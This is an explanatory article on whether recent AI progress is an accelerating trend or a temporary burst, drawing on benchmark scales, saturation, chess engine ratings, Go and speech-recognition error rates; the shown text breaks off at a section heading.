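# Is the past decade's fast AI progress an accelerating trend or a temporary burst?

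## What would count as acceleration and what as a temporary burst

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by scoring systems from different years on the same test, called a benchmark. Benchmarks cover chess, speech and photo recognition, mathematics, programming and many other tasks. On many of them, systems have improved more since about 2010 than in all the previous decades combined, and on several, progress sped up again after 2024.

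The past decade's fast AI progress could be the start of a lasting faster rate, a temporary burst, or the latest part of a much longer period of steady progress. A common account is that AI stalled before about 2011 and sped up afterwards, when researchers combined neural networks, a decades-old idea, with large amounts of data and computing power. If so, the years before 2011 are of little use for predicting the years ahead, and a forecaster should extend the recent rate.

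Forecasts depend heavily on which period of data they extrapolate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that this length has doubled every 7 months since 2019 and every 4 months since 2024. Over three years, doubling every 7 months multiplies the length by about 35, and doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 512. At the faster rate, systems would manage a month of software work by the end of 2027. The two projections differ only in the period of data they use, and a shorter period makes larger errors more likely.

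Testing whether progress has sped up at all also requires choosing a baseline, a stretch of data to compare the recent rate with. A baseline that runs from 2019 to the present includes the fast years, so it makes the speed-up look smaller than a baseline that stops at the end of 2023.

Most of the newer measures concern language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge, which a trained model can also use to answer questions or write code. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training procedure makes the kind of working that led to correct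 answers more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming better than writing or business strategy because their answers are easier to check.

### Steady growth also puts most of its gains at the end

Suppose some capacity doubles every two years from 1986 to 2026. After 20 doublings, it is about a million times higher than it began. The eight doublings since 2010 account for 99.6% of the total gain, and the last two years alone account for just over half. In any such series, the last doubling always contributes more than half of the total gain, because the gain after *n* doublings is 2ⁿ − 1 times the starting value and the last doubling adds 2ⁿ⁻¹ times that value. On a graph with a linear scale, the series looks flat and then takes off, even though its growth rate never changes. A graph of the same series drawn in 2010 would have had the same shape, with the take-off a few years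 before 2010.

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale, so a concentration of gains in recent years does not by itself show it. Exponential growth is usually measured on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line and acceleration appears as a shortening doubling time.

Expert impressions have the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that 65% of the AI researchers surveyed thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, 11% thought it had been faster in the first half, and 24% saw no difference. But a researcher who judged progress by absolute gains would have called the second half faster even if growth had been exponential at a constant rate.

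Evidence for steady growth comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), which collected counts of AI papers and patents along with benchmark results, and built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. It found exponential growth at roughly constant rates over long periods. Even the "AI winters", the years between the 1970s and the 1990s when funding shrank, do not stand out as exceptions. This does not show that nothing changed, because although papers have doubled about every ten years throughout, patents have doubled about every three since 2012. Most of the benchmark series also start too late to include a slow period, and paper counts are a poor guide to what the systems they describe can do.

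### Four readings of a speed-up

A hypothetical index of AI ability might gain 6 points a year for a long time, then 12, then 15 in the latest year.

If progress continues to accelerate, the yearly gains will keep growing, to perhaps 19 points next year, 24 the year after and 30 the year after that. A straight-line forecast from the data so far will be too low, and by more each year. The mechanism forecasters discuss most is AI speeding up AI research.

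A slope break is a single change, such as a new training method, that moves the index from one steady rate of gain to another. The index then rises by around 13 or 14 points a year. A straight line fitted to the years since the break predicts later scores well, while a curve that bends upwards predicts scores that are too high.

In a burst, the gains fall back, here to about 6 points a year, and the index continues to rise from the higher level it has reached. The simplest case is a level shift, a one-time jump after which the earlier rate resumes, so the data before and after the jump lie on two parallel lines. A burst can also be the steep middle of an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off towards a ceiling. Annual gains would then fall below 6 points and eventually approach zero. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, and early data cannot determine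 the height of the ceiling.

The speed-up may also be an artefact of measurement. Developers may have trained their models on questions much like those in the test, testers may have changed the set-up, or the scoring rule may exaggerate differences in one part of the range. Re-examining the same systems helps more here than waiting for more data. If the speed-up is an artefact, fresh questions or a different scale will show gains of about 6 points a year throughout, including the two fast years. The date of the apparent take-off will also depend on the test, coming later on a harder test of the same skill.

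In the year after the speed-up, all four readings fit the index about equally well, and with noisy data that could remain true for several years. One way to choose between them is to test how well each forecasts. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does this for several curves. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, represents a constant rate. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, allow both a jump and a new slope. An exponential bends upwards indefinitely, and a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), reaches infinity at the date *t*₀. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so errors on unseen data make a fairer comparison. However,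 the forecasts reach at most a year ahead, and a burst that lasts three years would look like a slope break for most of that time.

### The same scores on different scales

Suppose a benchmark score goes from 50% correct to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% in four successive years.

| Year | Correct | Gain in points | Wrong | Halvings of the error | Odds (right to wrong) | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
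| 1 | 50% | | 50% | | 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 25% | 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 12.5% | 1 | 7 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 6.25% | 1 | 15 | 2.71 | 0.76 |

If the error rate starts at 50% and halves every year, the yearly gain in percentage points also halves. Progress is constant in the logarithm of the error. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, progress slows a little, and the yearly gain approaches about 0.69. In plain odds it accelerates, with gains of 2, 4 and 8 in the first three years.

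Each of these scales is useful. The error rate matters to a firm that loses money on every mistake. The odds are the average number of tasks a system completes before its first failure, which matters to someone who wants to leave it unattended. Log-odds have a basis in test theory, where a standard model gives the probability that system *i* answers question *j* correctly as σ(*aⱼ*(θᵢ − *bⱼ*)). Here θᵢ is the system's ability, *bⱼ* is the question's difficulty, *aⱼ* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Under this model, log-odds rise linearly with ability. Epoch AI used this model to combine several mathematics benchmarks into one index.

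If ability in this sense rises steadily, the percentage score follows an S-curve. Equal steps in log-odds take a score from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The gains in percentage points grow and then shrink, but the logarithm of the error rate falls by more at each step. Gregory Lewis has argued that AI ability has no sound scale.

Pass-or-fail scoring can create a stronger illusion of acceleration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score *Z* rises smoothly but the benchmark reports only how often *Z* exceeds some threshold τ. For example, if a task requires ten correct steps and errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% raises the success rate on the whole task from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%.

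In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger language models were products of the metric. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some of these jumps, but researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes one reply, which ties the jumps to a critical level of pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text. This dispute is about how ability changes as models get larger or train for longer, so it applies to change over calendar time only by analogy. Still, smooth improvement from year to year can cross a threshold just as easily.

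A measure of progress based on task length also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by *b* for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of task length, and rise by *r* each year as models improve. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time then doubles every *b* ln 2/*r* years. With *r* = 1, the doubling time is about eight months if *b* = 1 and about four months if *b* = 0.5, although the yearly improvement in log-odds on any given task is the same. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on job tasks, notes this dependence and prefers to measure speed by the change in success rate. Both of its measures indicate rapid improvement.

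### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores come near its maximum and it no longer separates strong systems. Saturation can make fast progress look like a burst that has ended, because scores near 100% cannot rise much further.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks. It divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio *R*, and defined a saturation index as exp(−*R*²). The index is 0.78 when the gap is half the uncertainty and 0.02 when the gap is twice the uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or above, which the paper counted as high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks kept them private.

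Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the index that top scores can also bunch together far below the maximum because every current model is stuck. They call this stagnation. It can end when a new kind of model arrives, whereas a test at its ceiling can't measure further progress. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the ceiling is, and it may be below 100% if some questions are invalid. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of nine benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

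A benchmark can now be saturated within months of its launch. On 25 March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the player has to work out what counts as winning. People can solve these games, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists scores of only 0.1% to 0.5% for four leading models at release. On 3 September its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's new model.

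Some of that leap comes from how the test is scored. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1% instead of 10%. Levels that a model fails to finish score zero. This pushes weak results towards zero and makes later gains steeper. The 99.9% also depended on a harness, the software through which a model plays, that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. With the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Still, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Every leading model scored below 1% in March, so even 62.7% is a very large change on any reasonable scale.

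A harness can distort comparisons between years too. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand; on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. If testers adopt a better harness when a new model appears and do not retest the old models with it, part of the new model's apparent improvement will come from the harness. Training data can also distort comparisons. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained, intentionally or not, on material resembling its two earlier tests. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' private code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it.

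Whether a benchmark is saturated depends partly on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A graph of single-try scores would soon flatten even though the models could still become considerably more reliable.

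A long record of progress therefore has to draw on a series of tests. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* follows one such series in mathematics. About five years before the article, an OpenAI model scored 55% on grade-school problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the company's top model passed that exam easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. By 2026 an OpenAI model was solving open research problems. Scores on each test rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off, so no single test shows the overall pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links tests statistically through models that took more than one of them, which places all models and tests on a single scale.

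### Rates of progress and growth in inputs

Scores depend mainly on computing power, money and researchers' work, each of which grows at its own rate. A change in scores may only reflect a change in these inputs.

Douglas and Verstyuk write the relation as *Y* = *A K*^α *L*^(1−α), a standard form in economics. *Y* is research output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is their productivity. They put α at 0.2, based on the share of payroll in the research industry. Doubling computing power then raises output by only 15%, so it takes five doublings to double output. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every ten years, which is the rate at which the number of papers doubles. If the computing power used for AI began doubling every six months instead, output would double every two and a half years. A graph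 of output would show a clear break in slope, even though researchers would be turning computing power into results exactly as before.

Douglas and Verstyuk think that AI's share of all computing has grown, and that this may explain why benchmark measures rise faster than papers. Their formula fits five decades of data reasonably well, but this is weak support because any two exponentially growing series will track each other after suitable scaling.

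Other evidence also suggests that inputs drove progress. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example in which increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made in the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. They estimated that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving any of the five would have reduced it substantially. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

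*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases a practical test on this distinction. If progress and growth in the computing power used for training or experiments speed up at the same time, computing power may be the cause. If growth in computing power does not speed up, the cause is something else, possibly AI's own contribution to research. The cause also affects how long the faster rate can last. For example, growth in AI's share of the world's computing can speed up progress only temporarily, because that share cannot exceed 100%.

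## Computer chess: steady gains before and after 2010

Computer chess has one of the longest consistent records of progress in AI. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another at tournament speed on standard computers and published ratings based on thousands of games. The record covers 26 years before 2010 and 13 years after, and shows no speed-up.

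### How the ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system in the 1950s for human players in the United States. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For a rating gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316 and *E* is 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. Solving the formula for *D* gives *D* = 400 log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)). Elo ratings are therefore log-odds in different units, and a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year.

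Ratings only compare players within one pool. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) describes an American prisoner who reached second place on the national list in 1997, with a rating of 2789, by organising events among a small group of weak players. One writer who examined the games put the prisoner's real strength at 2300 at most. The SSDF tied its ratings to the human scale in 2000 through games against people, but today's engines are too strong to be calibrated this way. Pohl, who runs a current engine list, calls its units "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid suggesting a human equivalent. Gains within one list are therefore more informative than the top engine's rating.

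### About fifty points a year until 2020

The top program on the SSDF list was rated 1631 at the end of 1984, 3227 at the end of 2010 and 3586 at the end of 2023. The top rating rose by an average of 61 points a year before 2010 and 28 points a year after.

That comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because a 303-point jump in 2008 falls just before the dividing line. From 1985 to 2007 the record rose by 50 points a year, and from 2007 to 2020 by 49. Over the next three years it rose by only 13 points in total.

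The pace of improvement did not visibly change when programs passed the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on the Swedish list and Kasparov's record rating was 2851. By that count, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

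The SSDF changed its test computers from time to time, which makes it possible to separate some of the gains from software and hardware.

| Period | Test computer | Top rating, start to end | Average gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2001 | New models every year or two | 1631 to 2709 | 63 |
| 2001–2007 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2709 to 2935 | 38 |
| 2007–2008 | Change to Q6600, 2.4 GHz, four cores | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
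| 2008–2016 | Q6600 | 3238 to 3366 | 16 |
| 2016–2017 | Change to Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 3366 to 3406 | 40 |
| 2017–2021 | Ryzen 1800X | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |
| 2021–2023 | Leading program runs on a graphics card | 3578 to 3586 | 4 |

While the computer stayed the same, better software added between 16 and 43 points a year. Gains were faster before 2001 partly because the computers kept getting faster too. The change of computer in 2017 can account for that year's whole gain. The final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), rates five engines on both the old and new computers, and they score 28 to 79 points higher on the new one.

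The flat years after 2008 also show that a short record can be misleading. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at several rating lists and found decades of steady progress, a large jump in 2008 and no progress since. Over the next seven years the SSDF record rose by 47 points a year, close to its old rate.

### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change for clues about AI, measures such jumps in years of earlier progress. Its method, described in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is to divide the gain since the previous data point by the earlier average rate of progress, then subtract the years that passed between the two points. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress. Subtracting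 the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies this to the Swedish list and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, is about four years. The record rose by 57 points a year from 1984 to 2007, then by 303 points in one year. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 5.3 years, so it put the record about four years ahead of the trend.

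The new test computer explains part of this jump. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points when the SSDF switched machines. A new version of Rybka joined the list at the same time, and it also produced large jumps on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware. Subtracting 120 points leaves 183, or 3.2 years of progress at the earlier trend of 57 points a year, which is a discontinuity of about two years. This correction is rough because the earlier trend also includes gains from faster machines.

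A search for jumps can miss acceleration. If chess programs had gone from gaining 50 points a year to gaining 100 and stayed there, each annual reading would show a discontinuity of only one year, far below the group's threshold. The evidence against a lasting speed-up in chess comes from comparing the average rates before and after 2010.

Using the same method, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found ten events in the history of technology that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers looked for technologies with a reputation for sudden progress, so their collection overstates how common such events are.

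### Why exponential computing power gave steady gains

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and estimates how good each resulting position is. If it considers *b* moves at each turn, it must examine about *bᵈ* positions to look *d* turns ahead. When *b* is 10, looking four turns ahead requires examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead requires a million. A computer that can examine *N* positions can therefore look about log *N*/log *b* turns ahead. Multiplying its speed by *b* lets it look one turn further ahead, however fast it already was.

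In the 1970s, the programmer of Belle, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, tested the value of looking further ahead by playing versions of it against each other that differed only in how far they looked. Each extra turn added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and fewer above that. Grace cites an estimate that an extra turn required about six times the computing speed, since good programs skip most of the bad moves. These figures imply a gain of about 257 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

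Historical data give nearly the same number. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which at that rate would add about 34 points a year. The programs actually gained about 38 points a year.

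Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance. This probably understates the contribution of software, which also improved steadily over those six decades, so the two effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

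### Neural networks in chess engines

The methods behind much of the recent progress in AI also reached chess. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. But conventional methods were still improving. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still judged positions by rules that experts had written, and its developers rated it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

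In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to do this job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network learned from the program's evaluations of millions of positions. Since a move changes only a few pieces, the engine can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The network still halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine each second, but it judged each position better, which more than made up for the lost speed. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported a gain of about 100 points.

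The size of the gain depends on the test. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a 130-point gain from version 11 to version 12, the first release with a neural network. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests every version on the same processor, shows gains of 168 points in games with about 8 seconds for each side, 105 points with one minute, and 90 with nearly two and a half minutes. On the final Swedish list, which uses much longer games, the two versions are only 18 points apart, less than the margin of error. But *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) notes that a rival engine, Komodo, gained more than 100 points from its network on that list. For the most part, then, neural networks brought two or three years of ordinary progress at once.

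### Engines in 2026 and the problem of draws

Stockfish is still improving. Its developers report a gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, released later that year. Independent tests can show smaller gains. On the Computer Chess Index, version 18 is 10 to 31 points ahead of version 17, depending on the time limit.

Progress on that index has slowed. At one minute a side, Stockfish gained 59 points a year between November 2016 and February 2021, and 19 points a year from then to January 2026.

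Some of this slowdown comes from the Elo scale, because strong engines now draw most of their games. In *STC Rating List November 20, 2025*, Schröder (2025) counted draws in 64.5% of 243,600 fast games between engines. In another of Schröder's runs, *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 version of Stockfish won 8,937 games, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. It won 87% of the games that had a winner, but its total score was only 64%, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. If it had also won the games it lost, its lead would have been 140 points. If 90% of games were draws, an engine that won all the others would lead by only 35 points.

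Measuring progress in computing time avoids this problem. Stockfish's developers say that version 17, from September 2024, analyses games at least six times faster than version 14, from July 2021, at about the same quality. At that rate, efficiency doubles roughly every 15 months. In the 1970s, a sixfold increase in speed added about 200 points to Belle's rating. Versions 14 and 17 of Stockfish are only 61 points apart on the Computer Chess Index at one minute a side. Engines have kept getting much more efficient, but each improvement now adds fewer points.

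### Go

Progress in Go was much less even. Go has far more possible moves than chess, so looking ahead soon takes too much computation. Grace found that the best programs had been gaining about one amateur grade a year. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to select moves and judge positions, beat the European champion 5–0, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues give its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in 2017, a rating of 5135, against 3800 for the human champion. That lead of 1,335 points equals about 16 years of progress at the average rate for Go programs since the 1970s, which was 84 points a year even with these systems included. Hardware contributed to the leap, since AlphaGo used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. But computing power explains only 49% of the variation among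 Go programs, and the older programs were poor at judging positions, so neural networks could improve play more than in chess.

### How far the chess record carries over

Chess is a counterexample to the idea that AI sped up everywhere after 2010. Showing that nothing unusual happened in AI after 2010 would require evidence from other tasks. Chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, and programmers had spent half a century refining chess engines before neural networks arrived. A method that adds little to such a mature program may add a great deal where earlier programs barely worked, as it did in Go.

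Chess engines also did not benefit from the rapid growth in the computing power used to train large AI models. The SSDF tested most of its engines on ordinary desktop computers and kept the same computer model for up to eight years. If computing power had grown fourfold a year, the relation that Thompson and colleagues found implies that ratings would have risen by about 146 points a year instead of 34, at least until draws became common. Steady progress in chess is therefore compatible with faster progress in fields where spending on computing grew rapidly.

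## Speech and image recognition: the break around 2010 and the ceiling that followed

Chess engines improved at about the same pace before and after 2010, but speech and image recognition began to improve much faster in 2011 and 2012, when researchers adopted deep neural networks. These networks pass their input through many layers of simple units. About five years later, the record scores in both fields were barely improving. At least part of this flattening came from the limits of the tests, so it isn't enough to show that the burst had ended.

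### Word error rate and the early government tests

To score a speech recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript prepared by people. The word error rate is

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*,

where *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the reference. If a speaker says "she said it was fine" and the recogniser writes "she said was just fine", it has dropped one word and added another, for an error rate of 2/5, or 40%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

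American government agencies made this the standard measure in a long series of public tests. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a chart covering 1988 to 2003, starts with sentences read aloud and moves on to broadcasts and telephone conversations. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review by veterans of the field, explains that progress on each task led researchers to take up harder ones.

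On the first of these tasks, people read out queries to a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea", using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, or 35% a year, two decades before deep networks. On broadcast news, which was harder, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives a best error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before.

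Telephone conversation was harder still. In the Switchboard recordings, strangers discuss an assigned topic, with the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech. According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognisers in summer 1996 got more than 45% of words wrong on Switchboard and less than 5% on read speech. In one experiment Lippmann describes, people held conversations of this kind and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings, so much of the difficulty came from how people speak in conversation.

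### Switchboard from 1995 to 2021

Early recognisers got about 70% of Switchboard words wrong, according to a 1995 paper quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016). *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists the main results after that and reports an error rate of 8.0% for IBM's own system. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports 5.1%. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports 4.3%, which later researchers cited as the record.

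| Year | Word error rate | Average fall a year, in points | Average fall a year, as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | | |
| 2000 | 19.3% | 4.7 | 15% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 0.7 | 6% |
| 2017 | 5.1% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 0.2 | 4% |

The results for 2000, 2015, 2017 and 2021 come from the same two hours of recordings, the Switchboard part of a government test from 2000. The 1995 and 2004 results come from other recordings, so the rates that depend on them are approximate. The choice of recordings affects the error rate a good deal. NIST (2000), the standards agency that ran the test, reported an error rate of 25.4% for the best single entry, from Cambridge University, when the results included a second set of calls between friends and relatives.

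Progress in speech recognition stalled and then recovered between 2004 and 2015. Xiong and colleagues describe error rates levelling off at around 15% in the mid-2000s. By 2010 some observers had given up on the field. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes the writer Robert Fortner, who argued that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" short of human level. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats that accuracy had stuck at 80% in 2001, that more data and computing power had not helped, and that researchers found the same in 2006.

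The evidence for such a long stall was thin. A commenter at Econlib (2010) pointed out that the Switchboard curve on Fortner's graph ended in 2002, so it could not show what happened later in the decade. IBM's 15.2% error rate in 2004 was also better than anything from 2001. The official tests then changed, and by 2009 NIST was testing recognisers on meetings. The plateau was probably real, since researchers in the field describe it themselves, but few people were measuring progress for several years.

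If the error rate on Switchboard was still about 15% in 2010, it fell by an average of 14% a year from then until 2017. That is almost the same as the 15% a year of the late 1990s, when the rate fell much faster in percentage points. The clear break in slope around 2010 was therefore a return to an earlier pace. It would have looked like a dramatic acceleration to a forecaster who used 2000 to 2010 as the baseline, but not to one who used 1995 to 2000.

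### What deep networks changed in speech

Before 2010, most speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model, which treats sound as the observed output of a hidden sequence of states, each corresponding to part of a speech sound. The recogniser took a short slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and used mixtures of Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, to estimate how probable that slice would be in each state. It then looked for the sequence of words that best fitted both these estimates and a language model, which mostly relied on counts of short word sequences.

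In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network of up to nine hidden layers, trained on more than 300 hours of speech. The error rate on telephone calls from a 2003 government test fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. On four other tasks less like the training data, it fell by between 22% and 28%.

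Both systems in this comparison went through the recording once and did not adapt to the speaker, which isolates the effect of the network but also means that 27.4% was not the best result available in 2011. A one-third reduction would have taken about two and a half years at the pace of the late 1990s, and six or seven at the slower pace of 2000 to 2004. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the reduction on Switchboard at over 40% after further work, and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition.

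Speech researchers had long argued about whether they needed a breakthrough of this kind. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson introduced two papers from the 1990s that predicted small improvements would bring machines to human level. Levinson disagreed and argued that this would take a revolution in thinking. Neither view neatly fits what happened. The deep network was a large change, but it replaced one component of the recogniser and left decades of earlier engineering in place.

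Many smaller gains followed. In 2015, Saon and colleagues reached an error rate of 8.0% by training larger models on 2,000 hours of speech, combining networks of different designs and improving the language model. From past trends, they predicted that machines would match human accuracy within a decade. The next year, Microsoft announced that its system had done so.

### How researchers measured human error

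*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system got 5.9% of the words in the Switchboard test wrong, the same rate as professional transcribers. Over more than 21,000 words, it made about a dozen fewer errors than they did. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum commented on Language Log that he would have bet confidently against this ever happening. Xuedong Huang, who worked on the system, had not expected it to match human transcribers that year.

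To measure human error, the researchers added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a transcription company without telling anyone. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and another listened to it and corrected the text. This measured the accuracy of professionals doing a normal day's work rather than the best that people can do.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, checked this figure with their own measurement. Their contractor knew about the experiment and selected four good transcribers. Three worked independently, listening to each passage several times, and the fourth checked their work. The best of the three checked transcripts had an error rate of 5.1%.

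The gap was much wider on CallHome, the calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers got 11.3% of the words wrong, and IBM's best transcriber got 6.8%. Most of this difference came from missing words. IBM's transcribers may also have had an advantage because they could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's received it in short segments. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.1% on these calls, about the same as Microsoft's transcribers but much higher than IBM's best.

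An older estimate of the human error rate, 4%, had circulated for two decades. Lippmann took it from the errors transcribers made while preparing the Switchboard data. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, note that the only reference for it is a personal communication. They also cite a study of another test, in which careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and hurried ones on 9.6%. In their view, human accuracy has no fixed value, because adding listeners or letting them confer would reduce the error further.

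Another doubt, raised by Saon and colleagues, was that the test was too easy for machines because 36 of the 40 speakers in its Switchboard part also appear in the training data. When Stolcke and Droppo checked, their system did worse on the four new speakers, with an error rate of 7.5% against 5.9%. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, also did worse on these four, with 7.7% against 6.0%. The four were apparently harder to understand, though this is a very small sample.

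Human and machine mistakes were also hard to tell apart. Visitors to a conference stand picked out the human transcript from a pair of faulty ones in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

### Why the Switchboard record flattened

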